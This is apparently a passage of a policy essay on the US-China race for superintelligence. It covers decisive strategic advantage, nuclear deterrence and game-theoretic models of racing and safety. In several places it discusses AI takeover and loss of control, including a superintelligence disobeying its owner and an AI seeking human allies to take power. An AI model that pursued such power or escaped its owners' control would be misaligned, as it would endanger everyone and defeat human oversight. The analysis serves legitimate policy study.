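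A national project would therefore make less difference in the United States than its supporters expect, at least while investors fund AI companies so generously. It could make more difference in China, where combining the compute of nine or more underpowered developers would give one project roughly as much as a leading American company had a year ago. Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party can direct private companies towards its own goals, so China could start such a project, though this doesn't show that it wants to.

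### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

Alibaba made the clearest Chinese statement of intent in September 2025, when its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was only the beginning and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. In his roadmap, AI first learns from people, then acts for them, and finally improves itself until it surpasses them. Alibaba had promised to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, and Wu said it would spend more. The four American giants now invest $53 billion in a little over three weeks. Alibaba may be sincere about its goal, but its budget is typical of a company competing to sell cloud services.

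DeepSeek and Moonshot AI both say they aim to build AGI. Thompson reports that a leaked transcript of a May meeting with investors showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was devoted to that goal. Some companies also want AI to improve itself. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training". From what jacquesthibs can tell, Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Chorzempa, who calls himself an outlier, thinks they are more serious about AGI and self-improvement than most observers believe.

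Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect human-level AI to develop gradually through robots that learn from the physical world, whereas Americans more often imagine a sudden explosion in software. She suspects that each side prefers the route that suits its resources. China has factories and robots but few advanced chips, while the United States has the chips.

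The Chinese government puts more emphasis on using AI. Its "AI Plus" policy promotes AI in manufacturing, science, services and many other fields. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Xi Jinping sees AI as helping a huge range of industries, while Americans interpret every new development as a sign of whether AGI is close. People's Daily's *The intelligent economy* (2026), from late November, fits this description, with examples such as smart cars, robotic arms and driverless mining trucks. The essay in Hongqi Wengao describes AI as a tool of production and expresses hope that China can avoid the Western habit of adding ever more chips and electricity.

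Beijing is still unwilling to fall behind. In *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, Yu (2026), the head of a state research academy, treats faster AI development as a strategic question for the country. In July Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. In Qiushi's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentator added that stability without speed is stagnation. In September China's minister of state security published an essay on six main risks of AI, including a threat to the political regime. But Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that Beijing would not slow down.

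On November 16 the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, went further, publishing an article that warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language about existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The Chinese term, 智能爆发, can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. Some readers may take the article as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and it doesn't call for slowing down. But it makes it hard to argue that Chinese leaders have never heard of the danger, which could matter for talks between the two governments.

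The evidence suggests that several Chinese companies want to build AGI, that at least one wants to build superintelligence, and that the government mainly wants a stronger economy and less dependence on America. If the government were seriously racing to build superintelligence, it would probably concentrate its scarce chips in one or two projects, and there is no public sign of that. It could be doing so secretly, but a data centre large enough for China to overtake America would be hard to hide from satellites.

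American companies can't take much comfort from this, because the work needed for AGI is largely the same as the early work for superintelligence, and China could change its goal quickly if it saw a rival about to succeed. As a fast follower, China gets some of its speed from American papers, products and proof of what is possible, so if the American companies slowed down, the Chinese companies would probably slow down somewhat too, though nobody knows by how much. They have enough good researchers to go on alone, but they would have to pay for more of the failed experiments themselves.

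### Whether another country could compete

No other country is close to the United States or China. Segal counts 40 notable AI models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. He lists the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as middle powers that hope to excel in some part of the industry. But he thinks they may never catch up if progress continues to need enormous amounts of compute and AI starts to improve itself. Google DeepMind is based in London, but it belongs to an American company and depends on that company's chips and money.

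Money wouldn't be an obstacle for the European Union, where 1% of annual output is around $200 billion. But it would still have to create a leading company, persuade researchers to move there, and wait for chips behind customers who ordered years ago. Governments can build smaller models. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained one on public supercomputers and released everything, including the data. Any country can also download Kimi K3.1 Pro and start three months behind the public frontier, but keeping up takes new training runs every few months.

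Several of these countries could more easily obstruct the race than win it. The Netherlands has ASML, South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced AI chips. If one of them stopped its exports, American and Chinese companies would struggle for years to replace the supply. But all three depend on the United States for their security, so they are unlikely to do this against American wishes.

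## What the first to build it would gain, and what winning could cost

People who want their country to win the race to superintelligence usually assume that the winner could dominate everyone else. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as technological and other advantages big enough "to achieve complete world domination". Even the United States, which has had the world's most powerful armed forces for decades, has not met that standard.

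A smaller advantage would still be worth having, but it would justify much less risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that there is no race for GDP, because GDP has no finishing line. If countries that come second in AI can catch up later, they have much less to fear from losing.

### How a small lead could turn into domination

In Bostrom's account, the outcome depends mainly on how fast a machine goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish before any other has started, because rival projects are usually at least months apart. If it takes decades, several projects will be making the transition at the same time. For the cases in between, Bostrom expected progress to speed up once the machine did most of the work of improving itself, which would widen the gap between first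 and second. The winner could then prevent anyone else from catching up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the plan to do this the "dominance doctrine". The plan's final step is to stop all other AI programmes by force.

In "The Free World Must Prevail" (2024), a chapter of his essay series Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers making a century of military progress in less than a decade. They also automate the factories, so the economy grows by tens of percent a year and produces millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He adds that superhuman hacking might cripple an enemy's forces even sooner.

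Aschenbrenner's main comparison is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the one-sided result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved itself very quickly.

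The longer lead fits his comparison better. A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal pace, so a lead of two and a half years would equal 25 years of ordinary progress, and a lead of seven months would equal only about six. For seven months to match the gap in the Gulf War, military technology would have to advance 34 to 51 times as fast as normal. A lead of months therefore gives domination only if progress is much faster than he assumes elsewhere, or if hacking alone can win a war.

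### What a lead of seven months is worth

As described earlier, the effective compute behind frontier models grows about tenfold a year. If a follower repeats everything the leader does exactly seven months later, a lag within the range measured for China, the leader always has 10^(7/12), or about 3.8, times as much effective compute. That lead would not be decisive by itself, since the United States already has about five times as many AI chips as China and can't dictate to it.

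The same seven-month lead gives a larger advantage if progress speeds up, and a smaller one if the follower copies faster. The table shows the leader's advantage in effective compute once both sides have settled into the new pace.

| Growth in effective compute | 7 months behind | 3 months behind | 1 month behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year (present pace) | 3.8 times | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
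| Hundredfold a year (twice the pace) | 15 times | 3.2 times | 1.5 times |
| Thousandfold a year (three times the pace) | 56 times | 5.6 times | 1.8 times |

At the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues estimated for Anthropic, a seven-month lead would be worth a factor of nearly ten. If AI tripled the pace of progress, the follower would have to cut its delay from seven months to just over two to avoid falling further behind. As progress speeds up, copying matters more but gets harder, particularly if the leader keeps its best models to itself.

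Theft could still undo all of this, because a follower that stole the leader's model every month would never be more than a month behind in software. The leader also can't assume that any particular factor will be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single level of capability beats the level just below it. In their example, a state might need AI at level 30 to beat rivals still at level 15.

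Another way to judge a lead is to compare it with the rest of the world. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's armed forces even if it became a thousand times more productive. Today's companies are much larger. If the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute this year became a thousand times more productive, it would in this crude sense be worth $50 trillion, more than the output of the United States.

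Christiano concluded that AI would let one project dominate only if the change were fast, especially if it surprised most of the world. Kokotajlo disagreed. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he argued from historical cases that a leader could still come to dominate if progress were gradual and spread over many projects, although many people had told him that no project could then pull far ahead. The table supports him to some extent, because the gap widens without a sudden jump by either side. But it widens much less if the follower learns quickly from the leader, as trailing AI companies have so far.

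### Getting from ideas to weapons

Better research doesn't immediately produce a stronger army. The political scientist James Fearon makes this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House and RAND. If an AI system designed a brilliant drone swarm, someone would still have to build the factories and work out the production process. The armed forces would then have to reorganise and train, while officials and officers with different interests argued over thousands of small decisions.

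Robots could speed this up, but today's factories would have to make the first ones. Even if robot factories then doubled in number every six months, a seven-month head start would give the leader only a little over twice as many factories as its rival. The leader could win a long contest if its factories kept multiplying faster than its rivals' did, but those rivals would have years to respond.

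Cyberattacks are the best candidate for a quick victory, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Fearon accepts that a state able to disable an enemy's command systems while protecting its own could gain a lot in a conventional war, at least briefly. But the victim would eventually repair the damage, so the attacker would have to follow up with soldiers or missiles. Neither side could properly test such an attack in advance.

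### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

Aschenbrenner's state would also have to neutralize an enemy's nuclear weapons. He thinks better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, millions of tiny drones could sabotage the enemy's missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained.

Fearon argues that this is extremely unlikely to work. The attacker would have to destroy almost all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop almost all of those that survived, because even a few could destroy the attacker's largest cities. If it had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, it would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all. It also couldn't rehearse the attack, so its leaders would have little reason to trust a machine's estimate of the odds.

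The defender has cheap ways to make the task harder. It could build decoys, move its launchers at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or hide weapons on the seabed. If missile defence became nearly perfect, it could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country, as criminals smuggle drugs. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop. These measures are also dangerous, especially if they leave more weapons outside close control.

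North Korea is Fearon's best example of how little wealth matters against a nuclear state. It has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but the United States can't safely invade it. He writes that great-power conflict before nuclear weapons resembled a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. It now resembles an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome may win. This would still be true if AI made one side's economy ten times the size of the other's.

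Fearon seems right that decoys, randomness and the impossibility of rehearsing would trouble even a very intelligent attacker, though he concedes that his countermeasures would fail if AI could control people's minds. A state would need great confidence in its AI to risk its cities on a first strike. The obvious objection is that nobody can say what a superintelligence could do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares speculation on the subject to gorillas wondering how people might defeat them, and argues that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable.

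### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest historical case is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945 and soon used the weapon to destroy two cities. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb 49 months after the first American test, which gave the United States a lead seven times as long as the one calculated above.

Its four-year monopoly on atomic bombs gave the United States surprisingly little control over the Soviet Union. During those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. President Truman answered the blockade by flying in food and coal for almost a year. He also sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but they weren't equipped to carry atomic bombs.

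One reason is that the United States had very few bombs. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found in declassified records that it had nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. American leaders were also unwilling to start another war, or to kill millions of people to prevent the rise of a future rival.

In KatjaGrace's reading group on Bostrom, one reader thought the United States could have dominated the world if it had bombed Soviet cities at once and kept building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and would have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. Nobody can settle this now, but bombing the Soviet Union would have been an enormous gamble even with a complete monopoly on nuclear weapons.

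The monopoly may still have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe. Superintelligence could also be more useful than a bomb, because it could invent many different weapons, including some that disable an enemy without killing many people, which a democracy might be much more willing to use. Unlike a bomb, it could also help build its own successor. The case is therefore a reason to expect less from a lead than its size suggests, but we can't infer from it how much less.

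A counterexample from the same discussion is that Cortés and Pizarro each conquered an empire of millions in the sixteenth century with a few hundred Spaniards. Other readers objected that European diseases and large numbers of local allies accounted for much of their success. Kokotajlo answered that an AI system trying to take power would look for human allies too.

### Whether being first pays for companies

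Companies want the ordinary commercial advantage of being first. For a long time, research on consumer goods suggested that the pioneer, the first company to sell a new kind of product, usually did best. William Robinson and Claes Fornell found in 1985 that pioneers had an average market share of 29%, compared with 17% for early followers and 13% for late entrants. But the data came from surviving businesses, which had called themselves pioneers or followers.

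In *Pioneer Advantage: Marketing Logic or Marketing Legend?* (1993), Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis tried to correct both problems by using publications from the time to reconstruct the history of about 500 brands in 50 product categories. They found that 47% of the pioneers had failed and that the average pioneer had a market share of only 10%. Pioneers still led in 11% of the categories. The companies that led the market early in its growth did much better, and on average they had entered 13 years after the pioneer.

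Critics replied that the result depends on who counts as a pioneer. Golder and Tellis counted Chux as the pioneer in disposable nappies because it went on sale decades before Pampers, though it stayed small and many people think Pampers was first. Robinson and Sungwook Min later studied industrial goods and found that 66% of pioneers survived at least five years, compared with 48% of early followers. Being first seems to help in some markets, but it doesn't guarantee success.

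None of the products in these studies, such as nappies, helped to develop its own replacement, as AI might, so we can't use them to predict what happens if recursive self-improvement takes off. The studies are a better guide to the present competition for customers, in which followers have done well. As Aschenbrenner notes, Google seemed far behind when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but a year and a half later it was a serious competitor.

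A company that pulled far ahead might not be allowed to keep its gains. In the reading group, Christiano thought an economically dominant company was much more likely to have its assets seized than to seize the world's resources. A government that expected a decisive strategic advantage to go to whoever built superintelligence first would have strong reason to take control of the company before it succeeded. If so, shareholders shouldn't expect to keep the gains that are supposed to justify racing.

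### What a race could cost the winner

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a state military domination. They argue that this makes racing for it worse, because the winner would have to avoid a war with its rivals, keep control of the superintelligence and prevent whoever commanded it from seizing power at home. If, for illustration, a state had an 80% chance of managing each of these, it would have only about a 51% chance of managing all three, because the chances multiply.

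The race could lead to war, because a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may attack first. Katzke and Futerman think a racing state could avoid this risk only if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know how close it was to superintelligence, or thought they might still win. But if rivals didn't understand the stakes, there would be nobody to race against. Hiding such a large project would be very difficult, and if rivals still expected to win, the leader wouldn't have a comfortable lead. Good security doesn't remove the risk, because a rival that can't steal the technology has more reason to destroy it.

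Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a state would start such a war. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computing. But the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a race could make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous because so many advanced chips come from there. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so they might attack to stop a wonder weapon that would never have worked. The race could therefore end in war even if Fearon is right about deterrence.

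All three papers against racing warn about loss of control. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely it is, but they argue that the assumptions that make winning so valuable also increase the risk. A machine powerful enough to defeat the world's armies would be equally dangerous to its owner if it stopped obeying. It would also probably have to improve very fast to get so far ahead, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

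Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if a race makes AI develop twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, and that these models can do some of the research. This is a good reason to go beyond today's models eventually, but it doesn't justify hurrying through each new generation.

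Solving the technical problem would also leave other dangers. Besides an AI takeover, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four catastrophes that could happen even if AI did as its developers intended:

- Someone uses AI to dominate the world for bad purposes.
- A state starts a preventive war.
- Many smaller disruptions add up until society can't recover.
- People gradually hand over power to AI because those who refuse can't compete.

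If each of the five risks had an independent 5% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 23%. The paper gives no such figures, but it stresses that the risks rest on different assumptions, so someone who rejects one risk still has to address the others.

People who talk about "America" or "China" winning can easily overlook the danger that someone will seize power at home. Those in command would be a company's managers, the head of a government project or a few security officials. Katzke and Futerman fear that a machine able to overpower foreign armies would make a coup much easier, especially if the public and most of the government knew little about it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also casts doubt on whether the winning state would remain stable.

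The final risk is losing the race. Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of victory could persuade China to start racing for superintelligence. The United States might then bring about the competition it feared and lose to China.

Security specialists disagree about whether speed is the problem. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI, when states can easily misjudge one another. Faster progress would shorten that period, and AGI itself might help governments predict how a crisis would unfold. Miles Brundage argues that fierce competition already makes companies neglect safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. Kreps's argument depends on rivals knowing roughly how far the others have got. A race for domination gives each a strong reason to hide its progress, so Brundage's warning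 seems a better fit for the kind of race people are proposing.

### If the alternative is losing to a dictatorship

Aschenbrenner acknowledges that racing is dangerous but argues that a victory for an authoritarian state would be worse. A dictator with superintelligence could watch every citizen, detect lies almost perfectly and rely on robot police that never disobey. Past dictatorships fell to coups, revolts or foreign enemies, but this one might last forever. He says he doesn't know what China's leaders intend, but thinks nobody should have to depend on their restraint.

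This is the strongest argument for racing, and opponents of racing take it seriously. Katzke and Futerman agree that American domination would be preferable to Chinese domination if the United States remained a liberal democracy. They also explain why a state might race despite a risk of extinction. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider Chinese domination as bad as extinction, they will build it because 10% is the smaller risk.

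Different assumptions can easily change the choice, however. If Chinese leaders were sure to keep control of their machine, and American leaders thought Chinese domination half as bad as extinction, the two options would be equally bad. If haste then raised the risk of losing control from 10% to 15%, racing would be the worse choice. Many people would rate extinction as much more than twice as bad as Chinese domination. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere, said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

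Aschenbrenner also sees a lead as a source of safety. He writes that with a two-year lead, the United States could stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure its systems were under control, which it couldn't do with a lead of two months. But a country seven months ahead would have only one month left after such a pause, so its leaders would have to give up most of the advantage they had raced for. Rendall and colleagues doubt that they would. They note that the Trump administration talks of "global AI dominance" but has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would pursue the goals people gave it.

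They also ask how the winner would make the rest of the world safe. Without causing a nuclear war, it would have to either frighten China into accepting American rules or overthrow its government. If Fearon is right about deterrence, a democracy's victory in the race wouldn't reliably prevent the authoritarian superintelligence that Aschenbrenner fears, because China could build its own a few months or years later.

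Racing looks most defensible if a rival is certain to keep racing whatever anyone else does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case, which they think is unrealistic because each side's decision to race depends partly on what it expects the other to do.

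## When racing is rational: models and experiments

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. People who say that nobody can stop the race usually think of it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, sums up their argument: if we don't build AGI then they will, which would be worse, so we would like to stop but can't. Whether the real race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how bad a catastrophe would be, and on whether one side's restraint makes it less likely.

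### A race between two states

Suppose two equally capable states each choose whether to race for superintelligence or pause. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. If anyone races, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that reduces each state's payoff by C. At C = 1, going from defeat to catastrophe is as bad as going from victory to defeat.

If both pause, each later has an even chance of getting there first, without the risk, so each expects 0.5. A state that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, and expects 0.85 − 0.15C. If both race, each has half that chance of winning and expects 0.425 − 0.15C. A state that pauses while its rival races can't win but still bears the risk, so it expects −0.15C.

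| What happens | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| This state races alone | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both race | 0.275 | −0.025 | −0.325 |
| This state pauses alone | −0.15 | −0.45 | −0.75 |

At C = 1 this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whether its rival pauses (0.70 against 0.50) or races (0.275 against −0.15). Both therefore race and get 0.275 each, when they would get 0.50 each if both paused.

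At C = 3, the states are now in a trust game, in which each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Pausing becomes the better response to a paused rival once C exceeds about 2.33, the point where 0.85 − 0.15C equals 0.5. The states are as selfish as before, but each has more to lose from a catastrophe than it could gain by winning.

A trust game can still end in a race, because a state that expects its rival to race will race too. The worse both sides think a catastrophe would be, the less sure each needs to be that the other will pause. At C = 3, a state should pause only if it is at least 81% sure that its rival will. The threshold falls to 52% at C = 5 and 27% at C = 10.

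The turning point also depends on the risk. If the chance of catastrophe is r, the turning point is C = (0.5 − r)/r, which is 9 for a risk of 5% and about 0.67 for a risk of 30%. Two leaders who agree on how terrible extinction would be may therefore disagree about which game they are playing if they estimate the risk differently.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the dangers of a race make the contest between states a trust game. In terms of the example, they think C or r is large.

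Some executives talk as if they agree. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked if he would support a pause that all his competitors were sure to join, and answered "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Someone in a prisoner's dilemma could sincerely say all of this, because he too would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. The two games differ in whether a player would still race once everyone else had stopped, and that situation has not yet arisen.

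### Does one side's pause protect anyone?

In the example, once the rival is racing, racing is better than not racing by 0.425 whatever the value of C, because both choices carry the same loss of 0.15C.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes from this cancellation that rational players will sometimes deploy AGI even though they expect to lose on balance. Standard investment theory advises a company to wait if a mistake would be very costly, but waiting protects the company only from its own mistakes. If a rival's failure would destroy everyone, a company that holds back gives up its chance of winning and is no safer. In Tan's model, the size of the shared catastrophe therefore has no effect on when companies deploy. Tan calls the range of conditions in which they deploy at an expected loss a "suicide region". In the two-state example, it begins at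 a C of about 2.83, where the value of a mutual race falls below zero. A worse catastrophe widens the region because it increases the expected loss without reducing the incentive to race.

RAND researchers reached a more hopeful result. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries can each develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by spending less on reducing risk. Both tend to accelerate if the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived drawbacks of accelerating. If the drawbacks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that exactly one country will succeed and gives neither the option of refusing to build AGI, so it addresses the pace of development but not a moratorium. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026),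 also from RAND, similarly concludes that adding cumulative existential risk to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

Tan says the results differ because Abraham and colleagues study the decision before a race begins, while the rivals he studies are already racing. Both results can be true of the same trust game, because each side does best to race if its rival will certainly race and to pause if its rival will pause. Tan also predicts that "warning shots", disasters that fall short of extinction, won't slow the race. That follows only if a disaster leaves each side's expectations about the other unchanged. A frightening accident could persuade each government that the other now wants to stop, and in a trust game that might be enough to slow the race.

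The cancellation also requires that a second racer add nothing to the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a reason to doubt this, using a simple model by Joe Carlsmith. In the model, a developer's "safety range" is the highest level of capability it can handle safely. A developer about to exceed that level has to hold back until safety research catches up, but it may be unwilling to if a rival is close behind.

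Suppose that a second racer raises the risk from 15% to 25%. A mutual race is then worth 0.375 − 0.25C to each state, and pausing alone is still worth −0.15C. Once C exceeds 3.75, pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither state needs to trust the other. Each would rather let its rival win at a risk of 15% than compete at a risk of 25%. The threshold for C rises to 8 if the second racer adds five percentage points instead of ten, and to 42 if it adds only one. Nobody has measured how much risk a second racer adds, but people who cite a rival's determination as a reason to race are in effect assuming that the amount is small.

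As remedies, Tan considers making developers liable for disasters and making the winner share the prize. In the two-state example, pausing while the rival races becomes as good as racing only if the winner must hand over half the prize. Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, but Tan argues that liability could still deter developers. The same kind of failure could cause either a survivable disaster or a fatal one, and a developer can't know beforehand which it would be, so it would have reason to fear a lawsuit. This seems right where a court can enforce liability, but no court has authority over both states in the example.

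### When the leader would pause first

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which one state can be ahead. Racing carries a 15% risk and pausing carries none. "Pausing" here effectively means very careful development rather than a halt, because a state that pauses still moves towards superintelligence, only more slowly, and can get there first. If two equal states make different choices, the one that pauses wins about 18% of the time under the paper's main settings.

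The size of the winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. Safety, s, is 0.85 for a racer, and σ stands for uncertainty about who will win. The boost from racing is B = (1 − s)/σ. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A state then does better to pause

- against a rival that pauses, if C is at least q × W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) − 1;
- against a rival that races, if C is at least q × sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) − 1.

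With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the two thresholds are about 5.2q − 1 and 19.7q − 1. For equal states, q is 0.5 and the thresholds are 1.59 and 8.86. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning, q is 0.1 for the leader and 0.9 for the state behind it. Depending on C, the states end up in one of four "worlds".

| World | Stable outcome | Equal states | Leader has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | C below 1.59 | C below 0.97 |
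| Trust | Both race or both pause | C from 1.59 to 8.86 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Leader pauses, laggard races | Does not occur | C from 0.97 to 3.66 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | C above 8.86 | C above 3.66 |

A clear leader can be cautious because it would probably still win even if it paused, while the country behind has little chance unless it skips safety precautions. So, contrary to a common fear, the country in front does not have the most to lose by slowing down, provided it can still win. Under a real halt, it would give up its advantage.

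A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If W falls to 0.7, the thresholds for equal states drop to about 0.81 and 5.91. Whether the winner would dominate the loser therefore matters a great deal.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that leaders' estimates of C are rising, citing warnings from experts, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. Most of this evidence comes from Western countries and from before 2026. It includes President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Their figure of 15% is only a rough reading of surveys of researchers. The thresholds follow from the model's assumptions, but nobody knows which of the cases they separate applies to the United States and China.

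### How much safety racers give up

States and companies usually have to decide how careful to be, as well as whether to race or pause. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) made the level of care the central choice in their model in *Racing to the Precipice*, and much of the later work builds on that model.

Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The race depends mainly on capability when µ is large, but a team can win by choosing less safety when µ is small.

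In the simplest case, every team knows the others' capabilities. Suppose the best team leads the next by Δ and chooses safety s. The runner-up could just overtake it by choosing safety s − Δ, and would then succeed with probability s − Δ. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The leader is secure only if s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), so s can be at most Δ/e. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster because the other team is so close.

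The table gives the chance of disaster for µ = 2.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams reduces the risk of disaster, and more teams usually increase it. Surprisingly, knowing more about the teams' relative positions also increases it. If a team that doesn't know where it stands cuts back on safety, it risks disaster in every case where it would have won anyway, and gains only in the few cases where slightly less safety decides the race. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose by gambling, and one that knows its rival is close has a strong reason to cut corners.

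More competitors can sometimes make things safer. When capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, the winner of a larger field is less likely to be a weak team that gambled. With µ = 10 and full enmity, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%.

Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy also makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. In their model, each team chooses its safety level only once, so teams can't respond to one another. Because e is at most 1, the model also leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

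### When rivals can watch and respond

Companies adjust their plans as they see what others do. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance until each decides to stop for good. The danger comes from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends when both have stopped. A firm keeps going as long as further development raises its profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster over the same period. After that, it prefers to stop if its rival also stops.

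If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know the other is rational, neither goes past this point. A firm that stops knows its rival will notice and, with nobody left to outrun, will want to stop too. But the point may come very late. In one of the paper's examples, where a firm's market share depends on its lead, the formulas and illustrative numbers imply a 78% chance of disaster before the firms stop, compared with 22% if a lead had no effect on market share. The example shows that rational firms can take a very large risk before they stop, even when they see each other perfectly, though its numbers aren't estimates for real companies.

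If firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, the firm that stops first falls behind while the other keeps racing and the danger remains. Both may then race forever, which makes disaster certain. Distrust has a similar effect when each firm thinks the other might be a fanatic that never stops. With little trust, they always race to disaster; with moderate trust, they might either stop at once or race forever; and with high trust, endless racing becomes very unlikely. Faster detection can even do harm at moderate trust, because each firm is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop.

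This is compatible with Armstrong's result that information is dangerous, because that result is about knowing a rival's capability. A team that knows a rival is almost as capable has a reason to cut corners, while knowing that the rival has stopped gives it a reason to stop too.

In practice a company that pauses can start again, so *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). As safety research advances, it raises a safety threshold at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β. "Pacing" means advancing at speed g, in step with the threshold.

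The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster threatens firms that race ahead of safety.

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing isn't.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
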